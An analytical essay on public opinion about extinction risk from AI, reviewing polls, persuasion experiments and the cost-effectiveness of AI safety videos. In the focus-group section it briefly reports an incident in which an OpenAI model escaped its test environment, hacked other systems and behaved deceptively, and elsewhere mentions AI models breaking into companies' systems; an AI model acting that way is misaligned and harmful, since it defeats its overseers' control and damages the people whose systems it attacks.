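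There are also reasons to doubt that opinion changed so much. Over roughly the same period, YouGov's figure went from 46% to 43%, and it never fell by more than ten points. This is an imperfect check, because YouGov polled only Americans and asked about extinction, not control. Answers to questions about control also depend heavily on wording. In April 2026, 80% of the Americans YouGov asked were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making". Two questions about different kinds of "control" could easily get results 31 points apart without anyone changing their mind. Seismic Foundation itself announced in 2025 that concern about AI was about to become mainstream, which it would be unlikely to say if that concern had just halved.

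### The polls of September 2026

Several polls appeared in the three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) came out on September 16. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day and probably based on the same poll, reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a risk. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, attributed a similar finding to Politico. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

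The highest figure came at the end of the month, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That is 28 points above YouGov's 45% in April, less than six months earlier. Readers could interpret the difference as a rise in concern and credit the researchers who spoke out.

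Much of that gap may have nothing to do with September. Quinnipiac asked what AI "could potentially" do, and about three-quarters of voters had already agreed with a "could" statement in August 2023. Undecided respondents also account for some of the gap. In April, 18% of YouGov's respondents answered "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion. Among respondents who took a side, 54% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's, which narrows the gap from 28 points to 20.

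Quinnipiac repeated one question from March, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. People can become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about daily life. But Coxon had warned about AI that nobody could control, and 52% told Quinnipiac they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents.

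Even asking the same question in August and again in late September could not isolate the effect of researchers' statements. YouGov's figure had already risen nine points in the 16 months to April 2026. If it had kept rising at that rate, it would have gained another three by September without any resignation. Over the summer, AI models broke into real companies' systems, anger about data centers grew and an election campaign began. Politicians and reporters then responded to Coxon, so some people who changed their minds were reacting to a senator and had never seen the post.

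A survey that happened to be under way on September 8 would be more useful, because researchers could compare people who answered on the 7th with similar people who answered on the 9th, leaving little time for anything else to affect the answers. The comparison would still show only the immediate effect, and it couldn't separate the effect of the post from that of the news coverage.

### Estimated likelihood

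Asking people how likely extinction is avoids some of the ambiguity of "concern", but surveys with different time limits and wording are hard to compare. In April 2023, YouGov set no time limit, and 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Later that month, Rethink Priorities added deadlines, and estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. "Moderately" may also be a slightly higher bar than "somewhat".

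When people had to choose the single most likely cause of extinction, an estimated 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. These results are compatible with the other answers, because someone can think AI is quite likely to kill everyone and that nuclear war is even more likely to.

Rethink Priorities also asked people to guess what share of other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, a little above the 9% who actually thought so. There is no sign of a large majority who were worried but kept quiet, though some respondents may have hidden their own fears or just guessed badly.

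Another American survey, by Rethink Priorities, asked for the probability of extinction from AI before 2100. The median answer was about 15%, although the most common was about 1%. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% when asked about AI advances in general. The questions differ, but these numbers don't suggest that the typical American is less alarmed than the typical AI researcher. Few people have practice in giving probabilities, though, and a respondent who says 15% may only mean that extinction seems unlikely but they aren't sure.

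### Salience

In May and June 2026 the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters. According to the magazine's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

These figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes both percentages imprecise, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make very little difference to whether a voter treats it as a priority. About two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI in their top two didn't think extinction was likely, so they presumably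 had other concerns, such as jobs.

Saying that voters don't care about AI is too strong. If a poll asks voters for only their top two issues, an issue that every voter ranked third would score zero. Voters might also leave AI off the list because they don't see what a candidate could do about it.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, polls showed that doing so was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI salient. If they are right, publicity can do little to raise salience in advance, though it might affect what people demand once a crisis comes.

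Voters answered this poll three months before Coxon resigned and five months before the midterm elections, so AI may rank higher now. The Argument would have to ask the same question again to find out. Campaign activity doesn't settle it, because the large sums that committees favouring AI safety spent on the midterms reflect what donors cared about, and many of the candidates who mentioned AI were talking about electricity bills.

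### What the public may be short of

Barten and Alfour both blame inaction on a public that has mostly never heard the case. But about half of Americans already say they are concerned that AI will end the human race, and a quarter of voters think it likely, which is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. A campaign that tells people only that extinction is possible will therefore spend much of its money on people who already agree. The low unprompted figures suggest a different problem, which is that people seldom think about the risk.

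Low salience could justify more public communication if it gives voters a reason to act and something specific to ask for. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that when an issue has low salience, elites and institutions determine policy far more than voters do. It proposes mobilising the public, but a lobbyist could take the same finding as a reason to talk to the elites instead. She would have popular support, since 86% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

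People can also know a danger well without knowing the science behind it, as with nuclear war. In 2023 more Americans were concerned about nuclear war than about AI, and the British named it unprompted more than four times as often as AI. But few people know much about nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cause crops to fail around the world, possibly starving far more people than the bombs killed. Paul Ingram of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk surveyed about 3,000 people in January 2023. Only 3.2% in Britain and 7.5% in the United States said they had heard about nuclear winter from contemporary media or culture. Slightly more, 5.4% and 9%, knew of it from the 1980s, when Carl Sagan and others publicised it.

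The public's fear of nuclear weapons has therefore outlasted most of its knowledge of one of the main scientific reasons for that fear. The same could happen with AI, and none of the four measures would detect it, because a respondent can be very concerned about human survival without knowing how AI might threaten it. Karnofsky wants listeners to understand the danger well enough to argue that it is real, and pollsters would have to ask people to explain the danger to find out how many can.

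## Testing whether communication changes minds

Polls can show that public concern about AI rose or fell, but not whether a particular speech, video or article caused the change. To find that out, researchers have to give the message to some people and withhold it from others. Few have done this with warnings about extinction, and most of the tests from 2025 and 2026 lack something a convincing test needs.

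### What a good test needs

Suppose 45% of an audience is concerned about extinction before watching a video, and 55% is concerned afterwards. The video may have persuaded the additional tenth of the audience, but some people may instead have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, or thought harder about the question the second time. A control group, which watches something unrelated and answers the same questions, shows how much the answers would have changed without the video. If concern in that group rises from 45% to 50%, the video accounts for five of the ten points.

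Researchers should assign people to groups at random, because people who choose to watch a video about extinction probably differ from everyone else in ways that also affect their answers. The groups also have to be large. With 500 people in each, chance alone can produce a difference of six percentage points, and reliably detecting a real effect of three points takes more than 4,000 people in each.

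If the results are meant to apply to a whole country, the participants should resemble its population. Researchers should also contact them again some weeks later, because a change of mind matters little if it fades within a day. They should record actions, such as signing a petition or donating money, because agreeing with a survey statement requires no commitment.

### An hour at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of superintelligent AI. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

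*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an event that about 180 people attended, 89 of whom answered an anonymous survey both before and after. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents gave both estimates assuming, as instructed, that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

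The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ones, so the median could not have risen by less. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. If the 35 who moved had been equally likely to go either way, the probability of at least 29 moving up would have been about one in 17,000, so the shift is very unlikely to be due to luck.

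Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of two people, and had little room to rise further. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%.

The largest shifts were among people who had heard little about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
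| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) An argument plausibly moves people most when they first hear it, but Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard several striking new arguments might have decided that they had known less than they thought, which would put persuaded people in the "a little" row whatever they knew beforehand. The fall among experts comes from two people.

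We can't tell from this how the talk would affect the general public, because these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before the talk, their median estimate was already ten times the one AI researchers gave to nearly the same question in 2023. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have been the least impressed. The speaker was also one of the two people who analysed the results, and without a control group, we can't separate the effect of his arguments from the social pressure of answering just after he had made his case.

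A lottery would have solved much of this at little cost. If 360 people apply for 180 seats, the organisers can draw names and survey the losers on the same evening and again a month later. The audience would still be unusual, but any difference between winners and losers would be due to the event.

### Reading about catastrophe

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind, the researchers gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One excerpt included a warning that AI capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

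They recruited 100 Americans for this group through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 97 who passed a reading test. After reading, these people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe.

Hou and colleagues report the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the average answer changed than if it didn't. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These numbers don't measure how far the average answer moved, because a small but very consistent change can produce an enormous Bayes factor.

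Readers came away with a lower opinion of AI, but they barely changed their views on how much responsibility users and developers bear for AI-related harms, or on whether AI will replace human workers. The results were inconclusive on whether readers became more afraid of losing control of AI, the outcome closest to existential risk.

Hou and colleagues may have missed an effect because of how they asked their questions. To avoid repetition, they used different statements about loss of control before and after the reading. If the second set was harder to agree with, people might seem unmoved even though they had become more worried. The safety-testing result has the same problem, since harder questions in the second set could make opinions appear to change when they hadn't. The question about society was identical both times, so its result is the most trustworthy of the three.

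Another 718 people in the study read neutral explanations of AI and answered the same questions, so they could have served as a control group. But for the Doomsday packet, Hou and colleagues only tested whether people's answers changed after reading it. Comparing that change with the change among people who read the neutral explanations would be a much better test, and they have published the data needed to do it.

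### Conservatives, liberals and a real incident

Campaigners usually want to know which warning works best, not just whether warnings work. The research firm Engagious held focus groups on this question in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen so that researchers can see which sentences pleased or annoyed them.

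In the first round, the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). For the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

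Engagious recommends a script that starts with current problems (jobs, data centers, children, privacy), moves to the incident and then future catastrophes, and ends with specific regulations. The message "AI is dehumanizing" did much better than "AI is making people dumber", which failed because users didn't think it was true of themselves. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general, and some of the men worried that China would not restrain itself.

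The second script also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it included the new line about dehumanization. Any of the changes might have helped, and so might the news between the two rounds. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the research. Focus groups are usually small, and a client who wanted support for regulation would be pleased with these findings. The firm also tested an optimistic script for the other side and found its arguments weak, but the industry's own advertising agencies might have written a better one.

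Still, a documented incident could plausibly persuade people whom a famous name would not. If so, communicators would depend on the people who investigate and publish such incidents, and that work is largely technical.

In the first round, participants also supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a mandatory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners don't need to convince people of the extinction risk to win agreement with these rules. They might still need to do so to win support for a more drastic policy, such as a ban on superintelligence, or to make people care enough to act.

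### The case against leading with extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* goes further and argues that extinction is the wrong subject for a campaign. Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and his co-authors give three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. And they engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The paper therefore recommends campaigning on jobs, children and relationships.

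Research supports all three tendencies in other settings, but Trippenbach and his co-authors say they have no direct experimental evidence of them in the case of AI. The first reason also fits badly with one of their own examples. They list *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilised the public. They explain this exception by saying that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Those memories would make the danger feel less remote, but they would hardly make the film less of a reminder of death.

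Their evidence comes from a message test that Seismic and its partners ran on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking which of four messages were most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it was fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

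Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is a smaller worry than the method itself, which can only rank messages against each other. Suppose messages about jobs would get 10% of people to sign a petition and messages about extinction would get 9%. The extinction messages would lose most of the comparisons but still be well worth using, particularly for someone whose goal is to prevent extinction.

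Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One bad line about mental health ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore") lowered that theme's average score. Without it, the average rose to zero, the middle of the scale. Better-written messages might similarly raise the score for extinction.

Seismic's respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. Ganga Shreedhar, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics (LSE), gives an example in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. People told her team that gentle, polite messages about climate change would motivate them. The team tested messages on 350,000 people in what LSE describes as a randomised field trial on Facebook with the campaign group Extinction Rebellion. Urgent messages did better, and so did telling people what to do instead of asking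 them. If Seismic's respondents were equally wrong about themselves, the ranking could change in a real campaign.

#### A randomised trial in Britain

Social Change Lab's randomised trial of 3,467 British adults avoids some of these problems and, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reached much the same conclusion. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

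A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab scaled the index to the best theme. If so, extinction's score of 14 shows where it ranked but not how many people it would move. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The share who signed after reading about extinction would be more informative than the index, though still fairly imprecise. The Lab planned for eight groups in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If it kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people, and the signing rates of two groups could easily differ by five percentage points by chance. The proposal also lists the risk that messages which work in an experiment will fail to mobilise anyone outside it.

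*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* finds the same pattern in real protests. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a march, and residents of a small town can realistically expect to stop a local project. The difference may reflect what residents thought they could achieve more than which danger moved them.

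#### Why the Harvard result is different

Soares spoke almost entirely about extinction and apparently moved many newcomers, while the same theme ranked last in the Seismic and Social Change Lab tests. These results are compatible because the conditions differed. Soares's Harvard audience heard an hour of argument and reported what they believed. Seismic's respondents saw a short message and reported what might make them act, with jobs and children as alternative themes. The argument about extinction may persuade people who are willing to listen for an hour but work poorly as a slogan.

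The audience probably matters as well. The same post that calls extinction the wrong frame for a mass movement credits ControlAI with using that frame to win the public support of more than a hundred British parliamentarians. Advice that suits people who lobby politicians could therefore be wrong for people who buy advertisements, and vice versa.

If Trippenbach and his co-authors are right, the field might still need more public communication, but not about existential risk. They hope that anger about chatbots and children would lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability laws, which would also reduce the chance of catastrophe. They accept that it might lead only to age limits. Anyone who wants an international agreement on superintelligence would have to show how a campaign about teenagers' chatbots would lead to one.

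### Changing minds and getting people to act

Social Change Lab and Seismic both aim for action, and there is now good evidence that this is a different aim from persuasion. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two large experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to get some of them to sign a real petition on one of eight causes, including nuclear disarmament, while the control group talked about something neutral.

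The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. To count as having signed, a person had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the campaign.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the models' strategies. Packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's opinion of the petition. It was the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign it, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Across the strategies, success at changing opinions had no detectable correlation with success at getting signatures.

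That last result is uncertain because the first experiment had only 15 combinations of model and approach, and the second had only eight strategies. With eight data points, the observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in the signatures they produced, which left little variation to correlate.

The breakdown by prior opinion is more useful for judging AI campaigns. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. Another hour of evidence might therefore do little to get the quarter of American voters who already expect extinction but don't treat AI as a priority to act, while a specific request might do a lot. The people Soares persuaded at Harvard were newcomers, who might revise their beliefs without acting on them.

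But signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants had agreed to take part in a paid study. Few people will spend seven minutes with a campaigner's chatbot without being paid. Some of the strategies got plenty of signatures while hardly changing anyone's opinion of the petition, so a signature doesn't prove that the signer is convinced. Some people may sign because the chatbot keeps asking.

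#### When a moving message does nothing

Other messages move people emotionally without changing what they support. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested messages about climate change on American parents. One group read a factual report describing a good and a bad version of the year 2050. A second group read the same content as an AI-written letter from a stranger living in 2050, and a third read it as a letter from their own child, with the child's real name and details. The main analysis covered 1,654 parents.

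Both letters made parents feel more empathy for people in 2050, but neither detectably changed their support for a package of climate policies. On a seven-point scale, the estimated effects were −0.01 for the stranger's letter and −0.05 for the child's, and any plausible gain from either was below a fifth of a point. Parents who read the letters also thought the good future was less likely than parents who read the report did, which may have offset some of the benefit of the empathy.

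The result for donations is less clear. Parents could keep a 50-cent bonus or give it to a charity that plants trees. The letters raised the share who gave by an estimated three to four percentage points, but the true effect could be anything from a fall of two points to a rise of nine or ten. Powdthavee and colleagues therefore can't rule out an increase that would matter to a charity.

They also excluded people who had not opened both versions of the future, as they had planned from the start. More people dropped out of the letter groups, leaving 659 parents in the report group but 480 in the group with letters from their children. The parents who finished the letters were presumably more interested in the climate, which should have made the letters seem more effective than they were. That makes the lack of any gain in policy support more convincing.

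Everyone in the trial read something about the climate, so the result shows that an emotional letter did no better than a plain report, but not that both were useless. The closest equivalent for AI would compare a vivid story about losing control with a sober summary of the same risk, and campaigners shouldn't assume that the story would work better.

#### A control group that reads nothing

*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* shows how to test communication by comparing people who receive it with people who don't. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protests from a two-year period and drew 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. The 2,573 people who had just read one of these articles were more likely to mention the environment as an important issue than the 649 who had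 read none.

AI risk lacks salience, so this result is encouraging, although people are bound to mention a subject more often when they have just read about it. The sampling is worth copying. Seismic tested messages it had written itself, and Hou and colleagues picked three articles. A random sample of AI risk coverage, including the bad articles, would show how the articles the public actually reads affect its opinions.

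### How long the effects last

None of the studies above had a reported follow-up with participants weeks later, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Experiments in other areas of politics show that some effects last much longer than others. During the 2006 Texas governor's race, political scientists randomly varied when and where one candidate's television advertisements appeared. The advertisements strongly affected voting intentions, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. By contrast, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied ten-minute doorstep conversations in Florida in which canvassers asked voters to see things from a transgender person's point of view, and found that the reduction in prejudice was still there three months later.

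As a guess, an hour-long discussion at Harvard is more like the conversations, and a short online message is more like the advertisements. There is some reason to expect newcomers to drift back to their earlier views. They moved furthest and became much more confident after hearing one speaker, so the next good speaker with the opposite view might move them just as far.

Fading limits how much a campaign can raise concern and how long the increase lasts. Suppose each week's publicity adds two points to public concern, and half of the accumulated increase fades before the next week. The total increase would be two points in the first week, three in the second and 3.5 in the third, and it would never exceed four. Four weeks after a long campaign stopped, about a quarter of a point would remain. A funder who multiplied the first week's result by 52 to predict the effect of a year-long campaign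 would expect a rise of 104 points instead of just under four.

Persuasion doesn't always need to last to be useful. A signature or donation counts even if the person soon forgets the message, and a burst of phone calls to senators on the day of a vote can matter a great deal. Laws can also remain in force after the concern that produced them fades. But a campaign that depends on how people vote in two years needs persuasion that lasts much longer.

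Measuring whether effects last is not difficult. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) surveyed participants twice to test articles and chatbots meant to protect people against false claims about elections. Researchers could do the same with warnings about AI. The main problem is that some participants don't come back, and those who do may be the ones who found the subject interesting. Researchers can partly check for this by comparing dropout rates between groups.

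### From opinion to policy

Even lasting persuasion reduces risk only if it changes what governments or companies do. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public preferences on nearly 1,800 policy questions with what Congress and presidents later did. Once they took account of the wishes of rich people and organised interests, the preferences of average Americans had almost no independent effect. This is weaker evidence against public campaigns than it seems, because average and rich Americans often want the same thing, and the method does not count those cases as evidence of ordinary voters' influence.

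*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers another answer, that the study describes quiet politics, in which lobbyists do best because hardly anyone is watching. But Gilens and Page took their questions from national opinion surveys, and pollsters tend to ask about relatively prominent issues, so a lack of public attention can't fully explain the result.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* mentions nearly 300 American interest groups that historians have credited with changing policy since 1945. That is good evidence that such groups can succeed, but we can't estimate how likely they are to succeed without knowing how many tried and failed.

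According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, but the government's AI bill has stalled. Persuading a few of the remaining 11% would change very little. Getting some of the 89% to raise the subject with their MPs might do more, which is one reason to prefer experiments that measure action over those that measure agreement.

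Campaigners could test the link to policy directly. A group with money for advertisements in 100 of Britain's 650 parliamentary constituencies could choose the 100 at random, then record which members of parliament sign a statement, ask a question or vote for an amendment in the following year. Members talk to each other, so some of the effect would spread to the other 550 constituencies and the experiment would understate it. Even so, these actions are much closer to reduced risk than a survey answer given five minutes after reading an article.

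## Costing communication against technical research

A campaign can change minds and still be a poor use of money if research would have reduced the risk more for the same price. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to estimate what a dollar spent on communication achieves. They started with videos because viewing figures are easy to get, and hoped to cover research later so that donors could compare AI safety projects the way the evaluator GiveWell compares health charities.

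### The price of a minute

Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute (QAVM), a minute of watched video weighted for its audience and message. The score for a channel is

(views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) / dollars

The first three terms give the minutes people watched. When a creator didn't supply data, Abramovitch assumed viewers watched a third of each video.

Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a random person in the world, and higher for someone with more influence or at a turning point in her career. Abramovitch suggests it could be as high as a billion for the President of the United States. Qf is fidelity, or how well a video conveys an important message compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If you would trade two minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its fidelity is 0.5. Qm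 runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one you most want people to hear. The dollar figure includes the value of unpaid work and subtracts any income from advertising and sponsors.

Miles's own channel had roughly 7 million views. Assuming viewers watched a third of each video, the estimated watch time is about 31.6 million minutes, which implies an average video length of just under 14 minutes. Abramovitch put the cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years, so each dollar bought about 32 minutes. He weighted the audience at 12 and the other two factors at 1, which gives about 379 QAVMs per dollar.

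A Super Bowl advertisement buys about 8 minutes of viewing per dollar, or 24 when weighted by 3 for its mostly American audience. By this measure, Miles's videos are about four times as good as the advertisement before weighting and sixteen times as good after it.

Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good channels produce about 150 to 300 QAVMs per dollar. Two channels that earn their own income, AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, were among the best, as were well-made videos of ordinary YouTube length. Rational Animations, which had spent $4.4 million, more than all the others combined, ranked eighth. Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips produced only about 2 QAVMs per dollar.

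### Other people's weights

Trazzi had an obvious interest in a higher score, but he objected partly because the data were wrong. Abramovitch had underestimated the clips' watch time by a factor of about ten.

The rest was a matter of judgment. Abramovitch had given the clips a combined weight of 0.1. Trazzi replied that his viewers were older and richer than one would expect on TikTok, and that most of the watch time came from clips at least a minute long. He put the audience at 3, fidelity at 0.45 and alignment at 0.75, which multiply to about 1. (He had first put fidelity at 0.9, then halved it when he noticed that Abramovitch gave a respected podcast only 0.5.)

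He also thought Abramovitch had overrated Miles's audience. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and they all named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him. But Miles was the earliest of these YouTubers, and Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 people at Mox, a coworking space in San Francisco, or at a local social event. A survey like that will miss nearly everyone who watched a video and did nothing about it. Abramovitch accepted that his sample was biased towards San Francisco and AI safety, but replied that people who could do technical safety research were the people he most wanted to reach.

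The table recalculates QAVMs per dollar for the two creators. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Change | Miles's channel | Trazzi's TikTok clips |
|---|---|---|
| Original data and weights | 379 | 2 |
| Trazzi's own watch-time data | 379 | 16 |
| Trazzi's weights for his clips | 379 | 162 |
| Miles's audience weighted 4 instead of 12 | 126 | 162 |
| Miles's own watch-time data | 186 | 162 |

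In the first row, Miles's videos are about 200 times as good as the clips. By the fourth row the clips are ahead, and in the last row the two are nearly level. None of the weights is unreasonable. For example, Abramovitch gave the audience of Rational Animations the weight of 4.

The last row is also debatable. Miles thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants, which would more than triple his score. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include unpaid time. Miles has also made many videos for Computerphile, a popular channel run by other people, and adding those would roughly triple his watch time. Abramovitch did not count them in the watch time, though one reason he rated Miles's audience highly was that so many of its members come from Computerphile.

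Michael Dickens, a commenter, dropped the weights and compared views per dollar instead of minutes per dollar. Trazzi's clips ranked first of ten, with 217, and Miles ranked seventh, with 7.

Abramovitch's general reply was that people should copy his spreadsheet and enter their own weights, and he had already written that the results shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. That seems to me the right policy for donors. But Chen also said that the two of them were more confident in the relative rankings than in the value of one QAVM, and at least for these two creators, the ranking depends on whose weights you use.

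### Watching and acting

The formula gives a viewer's first minute and hundredth minute equal value. Dickens suspected that the hundredth matters far less. Abramovitch thought the decline was mild, and said he would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. That makes an hour-long viewing worth 17 to 20 two-minute viewings, compared with 30 under the formula. If value grew with the logarithm of the minutes watched, as Dickens proposed, it would be worth about six.

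Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, prefers to count what viewers do. His best example is a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that urged people to email their political representatives using a tool from ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI had 1.4 million views and, Trazzi believes, led to many fewer emails. Even with 2,000 emails, its rate per view would have been about an eighteenth as high. Siliconversations spent the whole video asking viewers to send the email, which probably explains most of the difference.

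Trazzi therefore wants to multiply views by the share of viewers who act, and to add weights for how neglected and how original a video is. Counting actions is an improvement, although he points out that it would miss a video that starts a career change lasting years. The extra weights seem like a mistake, because two analysts who differ by a factor of two on each of five weights can get results that differ by a factor of 32.

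Barten's Existential Risk Observatory has tried to count the people it has persuaded. He reports that 22% of people, on average, changed their minds and stayed convinced after seeing one of its media pieces, and he estimates 1.8 million converts in all. His figures for reading time and minutes per dollar imply that each convert cost 2 to 4 cents. At that rate, converting every adult in the United States would cost only $5 to $10 million, so the estimate must be wrong. Barten suspects that his readership figures, which mostly come from newspaper circulation, are too high.

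80,000 Hours (2025) has better data than most, but it is still very unsure what an hour of viewing is worth. Its video about the *AI 2027* scenario was viewed 8.9 million times, for a total of 1.4 million hours, and cost about $160,000, or 11 cents an hour. The organisation guesses that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, so enough viewing to match an hour of reading would cost between 33 cents and $33. 80,000 Hours thinks even the higher figure compares well with its other programmes. But it doesn't have good data on who watches or whether they change their behaviour, and it hasn't decided what it wants them to do.

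### The next dollar

All these figures are averages over past spending, as Abramovitch acknowledges, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar will achieve. 80,000 Hours is a rare case where the difference is visible. Its second long video, about an episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", cost about $174,000 and got 419,000 hours of watch time. 80,000 Hours puts this at 39 cents an hour, although its totals work out at nearer 42. Both figures are at least three and a half times the cost per hour of the first video.

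The first video had been out for three months longer, but views of both had tailed off by the time of the comparison. This was also a favourable case, because the videos shared a presenter, a producer and a channel that already had a large following. Neither result was a disappointment, since the team had expected only 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video. But a donor who budgeted for the second video at the first one's price would have been badly wrong.

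The costs also leave out some of what made the videos succeed. 80,000 Hours announced the first one in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people, and a new channel would have to do without such an audience or spend years building one.

Unpaid work similarly makes early projects look cheap. Trazzi had received four weeks' funding at $2,000 a week, so he put the cost of his clips at $8,000. Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks since the first clip, for a total of $26,000. Otherwise, he argued, creators could raise their scores by not paying themselves, and hardly anyone works for free forever. He is right, but counting volunteers' time at market rates only corrects the cost estimate. People who start making videos before anyone will pay them are probably unusually keen, and some are unusually good, so the next twenty people a funder hires may do worse at the same salary.

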